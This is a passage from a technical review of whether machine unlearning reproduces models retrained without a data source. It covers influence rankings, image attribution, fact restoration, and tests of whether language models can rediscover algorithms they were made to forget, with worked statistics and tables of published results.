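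The form of the constraint matters even more. In another experiment, Ling and colleagues added RA²'s treatment of retain text to gradient ascent. Accuracy on WMDP was 31.6 per cent without the addition and 28.4 per cent with it, so the model appeared to forget at least as much. However, accuracy on MMLU was 36.9 per cent without it and 57.0 per cent with it. If we took these results as measurements of influence, we would conclude from the first run that the unlearned text contributed 21 points to MMLU, and from the second that it contributed 1.

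Retraining can also restore knowledge that gradient ascent removed. Shen and colleagues attribute this to information shared by the forgotten and remaining data. Some of this recovery is correct, because a model trained without the source corpus would also have learned the shared facts from the remaining text. The final score does not distinguish it from the recovery of knowledge that only the source corpus supplied.

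### How damage can produce a ranking

Collateral damage alone can produce both patterns that Zhao and colleagues interpret as influence. In the invented example below, none of the three corpora has any influence. The loss on each ability equals the amount of updating multiplied by how easily the updates damage that ability.

| | Reading | Arithmetic | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A, 1 unit of updating | 1 | 2 | 4 |
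| Corpus B, 2 units | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Corpus C, 3 units | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Average loss | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Unlearning each of the three corpora damaged the same abilities, and corpus C only took more updates to unlearn. Those extra updates lowered every ability by more than the average, so C passes the test for a "high-impact" corpus. The ability losses from any two corpora have a correlation of 1, so all three also look interchangeable.

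Real results would reflect some influence as well as damage. If unlearning each corpus took the same amount of updating, and the true influences were equally variable but unrelated to each other and to the damage, the correlation between two corpora would equal the share of the variation across abilities that came from damage. Under those assumptions, correlations of 0.95, like those among the economics, finance and statistics papers, would mean that damage accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. But the correlations could equally be high because the papers teach the same things. The results for Wikipedia and the less-liked StackExchange posts are negatively correlated, which is evidence that one common pattern of damage is not the whole explanation, though unlearning different kinds of text could damage different abilities.

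GRACE probably updates the model by different amounts for different corpora, because each corpus has its own endpoint. Even small differences can matter. When Ling and colleagues raised the strength of RA²'s forget-side updates by a third, accuracy on WMDP biology fell by only 2.4 points, from 31.9 to 29.5 per cent, but accuracy on harmless questions that followed a WMDP question fell by 12 points. Unlearning two corpora could therefore do very different amounts of harm even if both seemed about equally forgotten.

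Another experiment split the biology text into four parts and unlearned them in turn, with 150 updates for each. After the four stages, WMDP biology scores were 54.6, 31.6, 29.7 and 27.4, and MMLU scores were 57.4, 55.6, 54.3 and 53.3. By the second stage the biology score was close to chance and had little room to fall, but MMLU kept dropping by about a point per stage. This is what we would expect if damage accumulated with more updates, but each stage also added new text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the updates.

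Repeated runs are necessary too. For gradient ascent with a retain term, the standard deviation of the MMLU score over ten runs was 7.3 points. With a method this variable, using only one run per corpus could misrank corpora whose influences differ by only a few points.

To tell whether a ranking reflects influence or damage, a researcher could collect the following data. The expected results are tendencies, since a corpus can have real influence and unlearning it can also damage other abilities.

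| Data | Expected from real influence | Expected from damage |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates and size of the weight change for each corpus | The ranking survives when the amounts are equal | The ranking follows the amounts |
| Scores at several points during the updates | Losses level off once the corpus's contribution is gone | Losses continue to grow |
| The same tasks in several answer formats | Similar losses in each format | Large losses in some formats only |
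| Sham unlearning, with text that should not matter for the test | Much smaller losses | Similar losses |
| Small leave-out models for each corpus and for pairs of corpora | Similar losses, and a larger loss for the pair if the two can replace each other | Little or no loss |

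## How closely unlearned models match retrained ones

Researchers have compared unlearned models with retrained ones for small language models, image models, and larger language models where the text was added by fine-tuning. Some of these comparisons cover only the ranking of sources by influence, which can be correct even when every estimate is too large or too small.

### A test on eight pretraining datasets

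Isonuma and Titov compared retraining with UnTrac, a method that unlearns one training dataset by gradient ascent and measures how much the loss on a test set rises. They used OPT-125M, a small version of Meta's OPT language model, and eight training datasets, including Wikipedia, BookCorpus, Hacker News and Pile-CC. They calculated each dataset's true influence using a model trained without that dataset for the same number of steps as the full model.

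For each dataset, they sampled 10,000 text sequences and ran one update on each sequence, with no retain set. The number of updates was therefore the same for every dataset, which avoids the unequal endpoints of GRACE. They repeated the unlearning four times with different samples.

The three test sets contain text that developers do not want a model to produce. ToxiGen has machine-generated toxic statements about minority groups, WinoBias has sentences that link occupations with gender, and TruthfulQA has false answers to questions. A dataset with high influence makes the model more likely to produce such text.

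The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true influences of the eight datasets, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. It includes three older methods that use gradients without unlearning. TracIn adds up the overlap between training and test gradients at several points during training. GradCos compares only the directions of those gradients in the finished model, and influence functions also account for the curvature of the loss.

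| Method | ToxiGen, equal sizes | WinoBias, equal sizes | TruthfulQA, equal sizes | ToxiGen, unequal sizes | WinoBias, unequal sizes | TruthfulQA, unequal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.419 | 0.743 | 0.314 | 0.403 | 0.518 | 0.246 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.372 | 0.813 | 0.582 | 0.393 | 0.275 | 0.360 |
| TracIn | 0.207 | 0.082 | 0.591 | −0.187 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| GradCos | −0.050 | 0.524 | 0.447 | −0.337 | 0.496 | −0.401 |
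| Influence functions (Arnoldi) | −0.068 | 0.559 | 0.250 | −0.343 | 0.584 | −0.362 |

UnTrac's correlations are all positive and mostly higher than those of the older methods. TracIn and GradCos did better on TruthfulQA when the datasets had equal sizes, and influence functions did better on WinoBias when the sizes differed. But a correlation of 0.42 is modest, because a straight line through the estimates would account for about 18 per cent of the variation in true influence.

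A correlation also stays the same if every estimate is five times too large, or if unlearning adds the same amount of collateral damage for every dataset. A developer can therefore use these results as some evidence of which datasets matter more, but not to estimate how many points any of them contributes.

The results depend heavily on the optimiser and its learning rate. UnTrac uses Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. When Isonuma and Titov replaced Adam with plain gradient ascent, the ToxiGen correlation fell from 0.419 to −0.147. With Adam at a tenth of the chosen learning rate, it was −0.127 and varied widely between runs. They had selected the settings on ToxiGen itself, so 0.419 is probably somewhat too high. The other two test sets are a fairer check because the settings were already fixed. Someone who unlearns a corpus from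 a large model has no true influences to use for tuning the optimiser.

UnTrac-Inv reverses the procedure by unlearning the test set and recording which training datasets the model then predicts worse. This works because a small ascent step on one text changes the loss on another by about the same amount as if the two texts were swapped. One run can cover any number of training datasets. On the researchers' hardware, unlearning took about 30 minutes per test set, while UnTrac took four hours per training dataset. The symmetry holds only for small changes to the weights, so UnTrac-Inv needs large batches and few steps, and its accuracy declines if the updates continue.

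UnTrac-Inv is not designed to remove a training dataset, so the model it produces cannot substitute for any of the eight leave-out models. Yet its influence estimates correlate with those from retraining about as well as UnTrac's do. A good correlation is therefore weak evidence that an unlearned model behaves like a leave-out model.

### What eight datasets can establish

Eight datasets are very few for estimating a correlation. The usual confidence interval for a correlation r between n pairs starts by converting r to

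z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.42 and n = 8, z is 0.448 and the standard error is 0.447. The 95 per cent interval for z runs from −0.43 to 1.32, which converts back to correlations from −0.40 to 0.87. A single result of 0.42 could therefore come from a method that tends to rank datasets backwards or from one that ranks them very well.

The same calculation gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.95 for WinoBias and from −0.50 to 0.83 for TruthfulQA. The interval around 0.42 would need 23 datasets to exclude zero. The formula also assumes that the datasets are independent draws from a larger population with roughly normal influences, which is doubtful for eight datasets that researchers chose by hand.

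Isonuma and Titov acknowledge that eight datasets are too few for statistical significance. With eight, a single correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant. To make the results more reliable, they split ToxiGen into 13 subsets, WinoBias into four and TruthfulQA into nine, calculated a correlation for each subset and averaged them. The figures in the table are these averages, so the intervals above are only a rough guide to their uncertainty.

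Averaging reduces the noise from the choice of test questions, but it adds no datasets, and the true influences for every subset come from the same leave-out models. If the model trained without Hacker News happened to be unusually toxic, it could distort all 13 ToxiGen correlations. The paper's error figures, such as ±0.063 for ToxiGen, measure the spread between the four unlearning runs and do not include this uncertainty. All six UnTrac correlations are positive, which is some further evidence for the method, though they share the same eight sources.

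### Tasks and answer formats

Isonuma and Titov checked whether damage to an answer format distorts UnTrac's estimates. They fine-tuned T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, on four small datasets at once. The test task was to give the number that comes after a given number, with the answer in numerals. Two of the datasets were for this task, one with answers in numerals and the other with answers in words. The other two were for counting the letters in a word, again with one dataset in each format.

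They then retrained the model without each dataset in turn to find that dataset's true influence. The figures below are standardised so that each row has the same average and spread.

| | Same task, same format | Same task, other format | Other task, same format | Other task, other format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.26 | 0.69 | −1.06 | −0.89 |
| UnTrac | 1.44 | 0.34 | −0.57 | −1.21 |
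| UnTrac-Inv | 0.98 | 1.01 | −1.10 | −0.89 |

UnTrac passed the test by ranking both datasets for the relevant task above both datasets for the other task. It also passed on a second set of tasks, finding a leftover letter and naming parts of speech. Several older methods ranked an irrelevant dataset above a relevant one.

However, UnTrac gave the format too much weight. Averaged over the four datasets, the effect of sharing a format was about 10 per cent as large as the effect of sharing a task under retraining, but 49 per cent as large under UnTrac. On the second set of tasks, it was 6 per cent as large under retraining and 65 per cent under UnTrac. UnTrac-Inv came closer to retraining, at −6 per cent on the first set and 17 per cent on the second. Because the tasks here were completely unrelated, the format error was too small to change which task ranked first. Real corpora differ less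 clearly, so an error of this size could matter more.

### Variation between retrained models

The noise in the retrained reference comes from the seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and usually the order of the training data.

If benchmark scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between one full model and one leave-out model has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With m runs of each, it falls to σ × √(2/m). If σ is 1 point, a comparison of single runs has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 2.8 points, and getting the margin below 1 point takes eight runs of each model. More runs reduce the error from varying seeds, but not the error from the choice of test questions.

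The noise also lowers the correlation that an estimation method can be expected to reach. Even if a method estimated every influence perfectly, its correlation with the retrained results would on average be about

√(variance of the true influences / (variance of the true influences + variance of the noise)).

If the two variances are equal, that is 0.71. Isonuma and Titov found that the eight datasets differed little in their influence on WinoBias and TruthfulQA, so noise could account for much of the differences they measured. They report no repeated training of their leave-out models. Some of UnTrac's apparent error may therefore come from noise in the reference, but the amount can't be determined without repeated runs.

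Georgiev and colleagues deal with this by defining exact unlearning as producing models with the same distribution as models retrained without the forget set. They trained 100 image classifiers without the forget set and compared them with 100 unlearned ones. For each image, they measured how strongly each classifier favoured the right class, called the margin, and calculated how far the two distributions of margins diverged. A divergence of zero would mean the unlearned models behaved like the retrained ones on that image, including in how much they varied.

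They measured this on forgotten images, retained images and images outside the training set. Earlier methods based on gradient ascent or further training often produced models that matched retrained ones less closely overall than the original model did. In unlearning-based ablation, leaving the model unchanged amounts to estimating that every corpus has zero influence, so by this measure those methods often did worse than that estimate. The experiments used small forget sets and image classifiers, so they do not show how often the same would happen with a text corpus.

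The same experiments show that fine-tuning can get close to retraining if it has the right targets. Georgiev and colleagues trained the original classifier to reproduce the retrained models' outputs, using less than 5 per cent of the computation that retraining takes. It closely matched the retrained models, even on images not used for the updates. This suggests that the main obstacle is predicting what a retrained model would output.

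Their practical method, datamodel matching, uses the predicted targets described earlier. On some of the retained images, its outputs differ more from those of a retrained model. The predictions also require a lot of computation, because the researchers trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models on different subsets of the training data to learn how outputs depend on it. They exclude this computation from the comparison because its results can serve many later unlearning requests. When the forget set contained related images, the predictions also had to include the effects of images on one another. The same would presumably apply to a text corpus, which is full of related documents.

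### Finding the main contributor to an image

Murata and colleagues tested unlearning-based attribution on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their method, GUDA, estimates how much each group of training images contributed to one generated image. It compares the image's evidence lower bound (ELBO) between models. The ELBO is a minimum value for the log-probability of the image under a model, and it takes much less computation than the probability itself.

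GUDA unlearns pictures of horses without gradient ascent. It adds noise to a horse picture and trains the model to denoise it toward similar pictures from other classes, weighting each picture in proportion to how likely it is to have produced the noisy version. In its exact form, this objective has the same optimum as ordinary training on only the retained pictures, which is how the leave-out model is trained. The practical version uses only the ten nearest pictures, omits a correction factor and adds a term that keeps the model's predictions on retained pictures close to the full model's. Murata and colleagues accept that this term introduces some bias.

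GUDA was checked on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, by training one model per class with that class left out and calculating influences for 2,048 generated images. The table compares GUDA with three alternatives. ESD is a different unlearning objective, DAS is a gradient-based method, and CLIP similarity only measures how much the generated image resembles the training pictures in each class. The table's last row is calculated.

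| Method | Names the top class | Overlap in the top three | Rank correlation over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 47.5% | 0.265 |
| GUDA with ESD | 61.9% | 45.7% | 0.241 |
| DAS | 71.6% | 47.3% | 0.267 |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 46.2% | 0.246 |
| Random guessing | 10% | 30% | 0 |

GUDA usually identifies the main contributor, and it took two hours, compared with 208 for retraining. But the main contributor is often easy to guess, since a generated picture of a horse was probably influenced most by training pictures of horses. CLIP similarity identifies the right class two thirds of the time without examining the generator.

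GUDA ranks the remaining classes much less accurately. A method that identified the top class as often as GUDA did and ordered the other nine at random would have a rank correlation of about 0.19 and an overlap of about 43 per cent. Most of GUDA's agreement with retraining therefore comes from the top class. That may be enough to decide whom to credit for an image, but a developer choosing a data mixture also needs to know how the other sources compare.

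The stopping point matters less for GUDA than for gradient ascent, as one would expect from an objective with a definite target. GUDA identified the top class in 61 per cent of cases after ten passes through the data and 73 per cent after 20, and its accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of that up to 50 passes.

The result also depends on how the retrained models are scored. Murata and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more direct estimate of probability instead of the ELBO. GUDA's success rate fell to 64.5 per cent and its rank correlation to 0.187, below those of DAS and even CLIP similarity. For the same retrained models, the ELBO and the direct estimate ranked the same class first only 68 per cent of the time.

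For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, on pictures in 60 artistic styles, then unlearned 16 of the styles, one at a time. Here GUDA replaces the description of the forgotten style in the text prompt with that of a retained one, and trains the model to respond to the original prompt as the full model responds to the edited one. It correctly identified the most influential style for 45.6 per cent of 320 generated images, compared with 33.8 per cent for CLIP similarity and about 6 per cent for guessing. The rank correlation was 0.239.

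The reference models in this test started from the same pretrained Stable Diffusion and were fine-tuned on all the pictures except those in one style. The pretraining data may well have included cubist or cartoon pictures. As with the Harry Potter comparison in *MUSE*, the test measures what the fine-tuning pictures in that style added, not the style's total contribution to the model.

### Good rankings from models unlike retrained ones

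*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) presents MUCS, a method resembling UnTrac-Inv. MUCS unlearns a generated image and ranks the training images by how much worse the model then does on them. The paper uses retraining to test the ranking, but does not compare an unlearned model with a retrained one.

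To check the ranking, they removed the top-ranked 2 per cent of training images for each of 20 generated images and retrained the model from scratch. They then generated the 20 images again from the same seeds. If the removed images mattered, the new versions should differ from the originals more than they would after removing random training images. The score is the probability of this larger difference, and a useless ranking would score 50 per cent. MUCS averaged 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, 84 per cent on a set of artworks and 76 per cent on captioned photographs. Two earlier methods that also unlearn the generated image scored between 51 and 64 per cent.

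MUCS stops unlearning when the model's loss on the generated image is close to that of an untrained network. A model retrained without the most influential images would probably have a much lower loss, because it would still have learned a great deal about images in general. MUCS still produces good rankings, because ranking the sources of one image only requires getting the order right at the top. That is not enough for estimating influence in points, which requires the unlearned model's score to match the retrained model's.

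The experiment also shows that retraining noise depends on how it is measured. When Serrà and colleagues removed a random 40 per cent of the training data and retrained the model, it generated very similar images from the same seeds. MUCS's performance on the captioned photographs dropped by 19 per cent when the researchers compared the original and unlearned models under different noise instead of identical noise.

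### Restoring what a model knew before

A corpus can make a model worse, for instance by teaching it false statements. A model trained without it would then score higher than the full model, and the corpus's influence would be negative. To measure this, unlearning has to restore correct answers as well as remove wrong ones.

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025), in *RESTOR*, tested whether unlearning returns a model to its state before it was trained on the unwanted text. They began with Llama-3 8B, which correctly answered 65 per cent of questions about 1,051 facts on 50 subjects, such as where Nelson Mandela was born. GPT-4 wrote 3,000 passages containing false versions of the facts, and the researchers trained the model on these until its accuracy dropped. They then used unlearning methods to try to remove the passages' influence. They compared the results with the original model, so they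 did not need to retrain one.

Gradient ascent and a related method, KL, removed the false answers but did not restore the true ones, and sometimes further damaged the model's remaining knowledge of the subjects. NPO restored the original answers in most cases. The three methods had scored about equally well on earlier benchmarks, which tested only forgetting and general performance.

If gradient ascent fails to match retraining, an ablation estimate that relies on it could have the wrong sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained on false passages scores 45 per cent and a model retrained without them scores 65. The passages' true influence is 45 − 65 = −20 points. If gradient ascent instead lowers the first model's score to 40, the estimate is 45 − 40 = +5 points, and a researcher would conclude that the false passages had helped.

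NPO's success is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable to unlearning in several ways. The researchers knew exactly which passages to unlearn and used a tenth of the facts to tune the methods. They also confined the corruption and the unlearning to the same small set of added weights, so the unlearning could in principle reverse the corruption. Llama-3 had learned the true facts before the corruption and may have kept them in its weights throughout. By contrast, a model trained on a source from the start of pretraining has no earlier state to return to.

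The model recovered facts more often if it had originally been confident of them, so recovery across a whole corpus will be uneven. Unlearning also worked less well when the false facts appeared among unrelated true ones, and Rezaei and colleagues got better results by isolating the false statements. Most documents in a real corpus mix useful, redundant and irrelevant statements that nobody has labeled.

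### What the final weights cannot prove

Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that even weights identical to those of a leave-out model would not prove that a model never used the corpus. Different training data can lead to the same weights, so the weights alone do not identify the data.

For example, if a model has a single weight w and learns by reducing the average squared distance between w and a batch of numbers, the gradient is 2 × (w − the batch average). A batch containing 1 and 3 gives the same gradient as a batch containing 0 and 4, because both average 2. Two models trained on these batches from the same starting point would be identical after every step, although they share no data, so no one could tell from the final weight alone which numbers produced it.

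A model's outputs are also not enough to show whether it has forgotten something. A model that has forgotten something and one that hasn't may give the same prediction on every ordinary test input, as Mazhar and Galhotra (2025) note in *CAFÉ*, which tests whether a model still depends on an input feature such as a person's location.

This argument matters most for legal or privacy claims that a model did not use certain data, because those claims require evidence of how the model was trained. Ablation only requires the unlearned model's score to be right, but the argument still applies to the retrained reference model. If a developer publishes a model as the version trained without the corpus, other researchers need its training records to confirm that.

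### Checks on larger language models

The OPT test uses real pretraining corpora, but Llama-2-7B, the model Zhao and colleagues used to rank 48 corpora, has about 56 times as many parameters as OPT-125M. Isonuma and Titov say that their methods would need to be validated against retraining in various settings and tasks before practical use.

Three of the comparisons with a reference model involve language models of more than a billion parameters: the answer-format test on T5-XL, the Harry Potter and news tests in *MUSE*, and *RESTOR*. In all three, researchers added the relevant text after pretraining. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such text is easier to unlearn than text from pretraining, so success in these tests may not carry over to pretraining text. Ling and colleagues' comparison with the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model involves pretraining, but it does not give the error in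 any estimate of influence.

GRACE's retraining rounds and separate endpoints could also make its accuracy differ from UnTrac's. UnTrac's correlations therefore don't show that the ranking of the 48 corpora is accurate, even if they would be as high in a model of that size.

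## Testing whether a model can rediscover what it was made to forget

Researchers have also proposed using unlearning to test whether language models can produce new scientific knowledge. A model that proves a known theorem may only be remembering the proof. In *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), Robert Yang suggests making the model forget the theorem and then asking it to prove it again. The unlearned model again stands in for a leave-out model, here one that has never read about the theorem.

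### Yang's proposal

The test has three steps:

1. Choose a target result and identify its forget-closure. Yang includes every direct statement of the result (with its proofs and code), paraphrases, intermediate lemmas, chains of inference that lead to it, and other formulations that give the same answer.
2. Unlearn the whole closure, using a method meant to remove information and not just suppress it, and check that the information has gone.
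3. Give the model only axioms and tools from outside the closure and ask it to derive the result. For a theorem, a proof assistant such as Lean checks each step. For an algorithm, the program has to pass a hidden set of tests.

Yang recommends starting with mathematics and algorithms because a computer can check the answers. In later tests, a model might have to rederive an equation in physics or a synthesis route in chemistry. *Unlearning as Ablation* is a position paper written for a 2025 workshop on AI for science. It reports no experiments, even in its latest version.

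Automatic checking shows whether an answer is right, but Yang wants to know how the model arrived at it. He writes that "success implies constructive generation, while failure implies dependence on stored fragments". Both inferences depend on what the unlearning did to the model.

### The string-search example

One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), which finds a pattern of characters in a longer text. A simple search compares the pattern with the text at one position, moves the pattern along by one character after a mismatch, and starts again. For a pattern of length m and a text of length n, this can take about m × n comparisons. KMP takes about m + n steps because it never goes back in the text.

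It does this by building a table from the pattern. For each opening stretch of the pattern, the table gives the length of the longest shorter string that both begins and ends that stretch. For ABABC, the entries are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 0. Suppose the search has matched ABAB but the next character is not C. The last two matched characters, AB, are also the first two characters of the pattern, so the search continues from the pattern's third character.

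Yang would remove all explanations, code templates and paraphrases of KMP. His general definition covers more, as these illustrations show.

| Part of the forget-closure | What it might contain for KMP |
|---|---|
| Direct statements | Textbook descriptions, proofs of its speed, code in every programming language |
| Paraphrases | Accounts that call the table a "failure function" or "prefix function" |
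| Lemmas | The rule for calculating each table entry from earlier ones |
| Chains of inference | The Aho–Corasick algorithm, which extends KMP to many patterns at once |
| Other routes to the same answer | The Z algorithm, which also finds a pattern in about m + n steps |

It is hard to say where this list should end. Computer science students learn about automata, simple machines that read one character at a time and update a state. An automaton searching for a pattern only has to keep track of how much of the pattern matches the end of the text read so far. Working out how its state changes after a mismatch leads to the same table. Donald Knuth reached the algorithm from a theorem about automata. Including automata theory in the closure would mean removing much of the model's general knowledge of computing too, but excluding it would leave the model a short way to derive the algorithm.

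Yang's own description has this problem. After the unlearning, he would have the model derive a fast search from first principles, for example by reasoning about prefix functions. But the prefix function is the central idea of KMP, so a model that retains it has little left to discover.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a formal definition that makes the difficulty clearer. Let K be the facts a model knows, U the facts removed from it, and R a set of rules of inference. Write Ω(K \ U, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. The model has deeply unlearned a target T if

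T ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

If the model can still derive T from the remaining facts using those rules, then T was in that set and the unlearning was not deep. By this definition, a model can rediscover a deeply unlearned result only if someone gives it new premises or rules. Yang supplies axioms, but any axioms sufficient to derive the result also start a chain of inference to it, and his definition would put that chain in the closure. A workable test has to block short derivations and allow long ones. Where the researcher draws that line largely determines how hard the test is.

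### Forgetting facts that follow from other facts

Deep unlearning is difficult even with a complete list of facts and rules. Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. For example, if Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child. They taught the facts to four language models and tried to make each model forget 55 of the relationships, one at a time.

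Gradient ascent could remove a single relationship with little loss of other facts. It was much harder to also remove the facts that implied that relationship. None of the four methods tested could remove at least 80 per cent of a set of facts whose removal would block the inference while keeping at least 80 per cent of the rest. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, which reached the required level of removal but kept only 77 per cent of the other facts.

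Researchers can also block an inference in more than one way. Forgetting either Camila's husband or Wyatt's father is enough to block the inference that Wyatt is Camila's child. For more than half of the facts in the dataset, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would work. Two researchers could remove different valid sets and leave the model with different premises for rediscovering the same result.

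*Making LLMs Truly Forget* applies the idea to facts that larger models learned in pretraining. The targets were 100 relationships between Harry Potter characters. A search program queried each model and examined its internal activations to find chains of facts that implied each target. The experiment compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus all the supporting facts found, and the targets plus a smaller selection of those facts that broke every chain found. The table gives the results for gradient ascent, scored out of 100. BBH tests reasoning.

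| Model and forget set | Weakening of supporting chains | Nearby answers unchanged | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, original | 0 | 100 | 76.0 | 81.4 |
| Targets only | 55.2 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| All supporting facts | 100 | 0 | 73.8 | 0 |
| Selected supporting facts | 69.0 | 90.5 | 75.6 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, original | 0 | 100 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Targets only | 79.9 | 88.5 | 81.6 | 89.4 |
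| All supporting facts | 96.3 | 70.7 | 81.4 | 87.4 |
| Selected supporting facts | 92.6 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 88.6 |

Yang's test calls for something like the "all supporting facts" rows. Unlearning that much destroyed Gemma's ability to solve reasoning problems, so a failure to rediscover anything afterwards would be uninformative. Qwen retained much more of this ability, which suggests that the damage isn't inevitable. Unlearning the smaller selection avoided the collapse on Gemma but left many of the supporting chains usable.

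The search also missed some routes to a target. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph built from the books, and it found none for 7 per cent of the targets. Family ties in a finished series of novels are probably much easier to list than the ways of arriving at an algorithm.

### A trial with 20 algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, turned Yang's proposal into an experiment. (They are a different team from the one that ranked 48 corpora.) They made three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters forget 20 well-known algorithms, including KMP, one at a time. After initial training on refusals, they asked the model questions about the algorithm and used reinforcement learning to reward readable answers that revealed nothing about it. They did not try to remove a full forget-closure.

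The researchers then gave the unlearned models programming problems that called for the forgotten algorithm, with time limits to rule out slow solutions. A model could run its code, and after a failed attempt it received comments from a second copy of itself. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint, and a step-by-step explanation. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for KMP.

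| | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no hint | 100.0 | 93.8 | 89.1 |
| Unlearned, no hint | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unlearned, general hint | 15.6 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Unlearned, step-by-step explanation | 56.2 | 31.2 | 85.9 |
| Original, step-by-step explanation | 100.0 | 91.4 | 93.8 |

Without hints, none of the three models recovered KMP or eight of the other algorithms. The algorithms they did recover were mostly the simpler ones. Zhao, Luo and colleagues accept that unlearning may leave some knowledge behind, so they treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent such algorithms. They conclude that this ability is limited.

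Residual knowledge does push the recovery rate up, but damage pushes it down. Let g be the probability that a leave-out model would solve the problem, r the probability that residual knowledge supplies a solution when the model could not have derived one, and d the probability that damage spoils a solution the model would otherwise have given. If these act independently,

recovery rate = (1 − d) × [g + (1 − g) × r].

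Suppose the true rate, g, is 10 per cent. With r at 30 per cent and d at 50 per cent, the recovery rate is 18.5 per cent, so the model looks more inventive than it is. With r at 5 per cent and d at 80 per cent, the recovery rate is 2.9 per cent, well below g. The recovery rate is a reliable upper bound on g only if the damage, d, is small.

There are reasons to suspect that unlearning damaged the models. The training rewarded them for not revealing the algorithm, and a correct solution to the programming problem reveals it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping programming problems out of the unlearning data, and they point out that hints restored much of the lost performance. But even with a step-by-step explanation, which leaves nothing to invent, the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded on KMP only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the original.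 Something other than a lack of inventiveness must account for that gap. Gemma's gap is much smaller, so its zero success rate without hints is better evidence that it had relied on memory. Even so, Gemma might have been withholding the algorithm, since a model trained to do that might still be willing to implement one that the user has just described.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can fail a test completely without losing any knowledge. They left the weights unchanged and only prevented the models from generating tokens that begin the names of algorithms. The success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four models and 20 algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success with the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to cut a network in two, dropped from 69.5 per cent to zero, while its success with KMP hardly changed. Zhao, Luo and colleagues infer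 that models rely too heavily on names to retrieve what they have memorised. That is plausible, although the blocked tokens also occur in ordinary words, and scores on a mathematics competition fell by 6 points on average.

Successes can be just as misleading. Before unlearning, Gemma solved 52.3 per cent of the problems for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths in a network. Afterwards, it solved 88.3 per cent. Forgetting the algorithm is unlikely to have helped, so the extra training presumably changed how the model approached the problems. The unlearned model still revealed knowledge of the algorithm on about a quarter of the test questions about it, so its solutions could have come from memory. Each result comes from a single unlearning run.

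### Whether Yang's safeguards are enough

Yang expects unlearning to be imperfect and proposes checks for leakage. After unlearning, researchers would ask about the result the model was meant to forget, using reworded questions and chains of inference. They would also look for traces of it in the model's activations and test whether a little retraining or prompting brings it back.

Such checks can expose shallow forgetting. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found this with research claims in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (ICML 2026 lists the paper under an earlier title). They took 438 claims from 245 computer science, medical and retracted papers in Dolma, an open training corpus. For each claim, they had GPT-5 write several questions in different formats, such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank. They then split the questions into two sets, made the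 model unlearn one, and tested it on both.

When Paul and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain term on OLMo-3-7B and the computer science claims, accuracy fell from 94.2 to 58.2 per cent on the unlearned questions, but only from 89.2 to 88.2 per cent on other questions about the same claims. They conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings. Their results for Llama-3-8B are more mixed. NPO with a retain term, applied to the medical claims, reduced accuracy from 71.9 to 26.7 per cent on the unlearned questions and from 56.5 to 15.4 per cent on the others. But the model's MMLU score also fell from 64.8 to 47.3, so some of the drop on the other questions was probably due to general damage to the model.

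A correct answer to a reworded question doesn't always mean that the model remembers the claim. One claim in the dataset is that training a multilingual model on English job titles improves its ranking of skills for English titles and worsens it for titles in other languages. A model that knows how such training usually works could guess this without having seen the paper. This is a particular problem for Yang's checks on chains of inference. A model that can infer the result from the remaining facts will fail these checks, even though his test is meant to measure that ability. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for forgetting, likewise counts any knowledge a model can infer as a leak. That makes sense when the goal is privacy, but it would disqualify a genuine rediscovery.

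Yang would test the model on unrelated benchmarks, such as part of MMLU, to detect damage. But this can reveal little. After Gemma unlearned all the supporting facts, its MMLU score dropped by only about 2 points, while its score on reasoning problems dropped to zero. Testing whether the model can still derive other results of similar difficulty in the same field would be more useful. The step-by-step hints are also a good check because they show whether the model can carry out a solution it does not have to discover.

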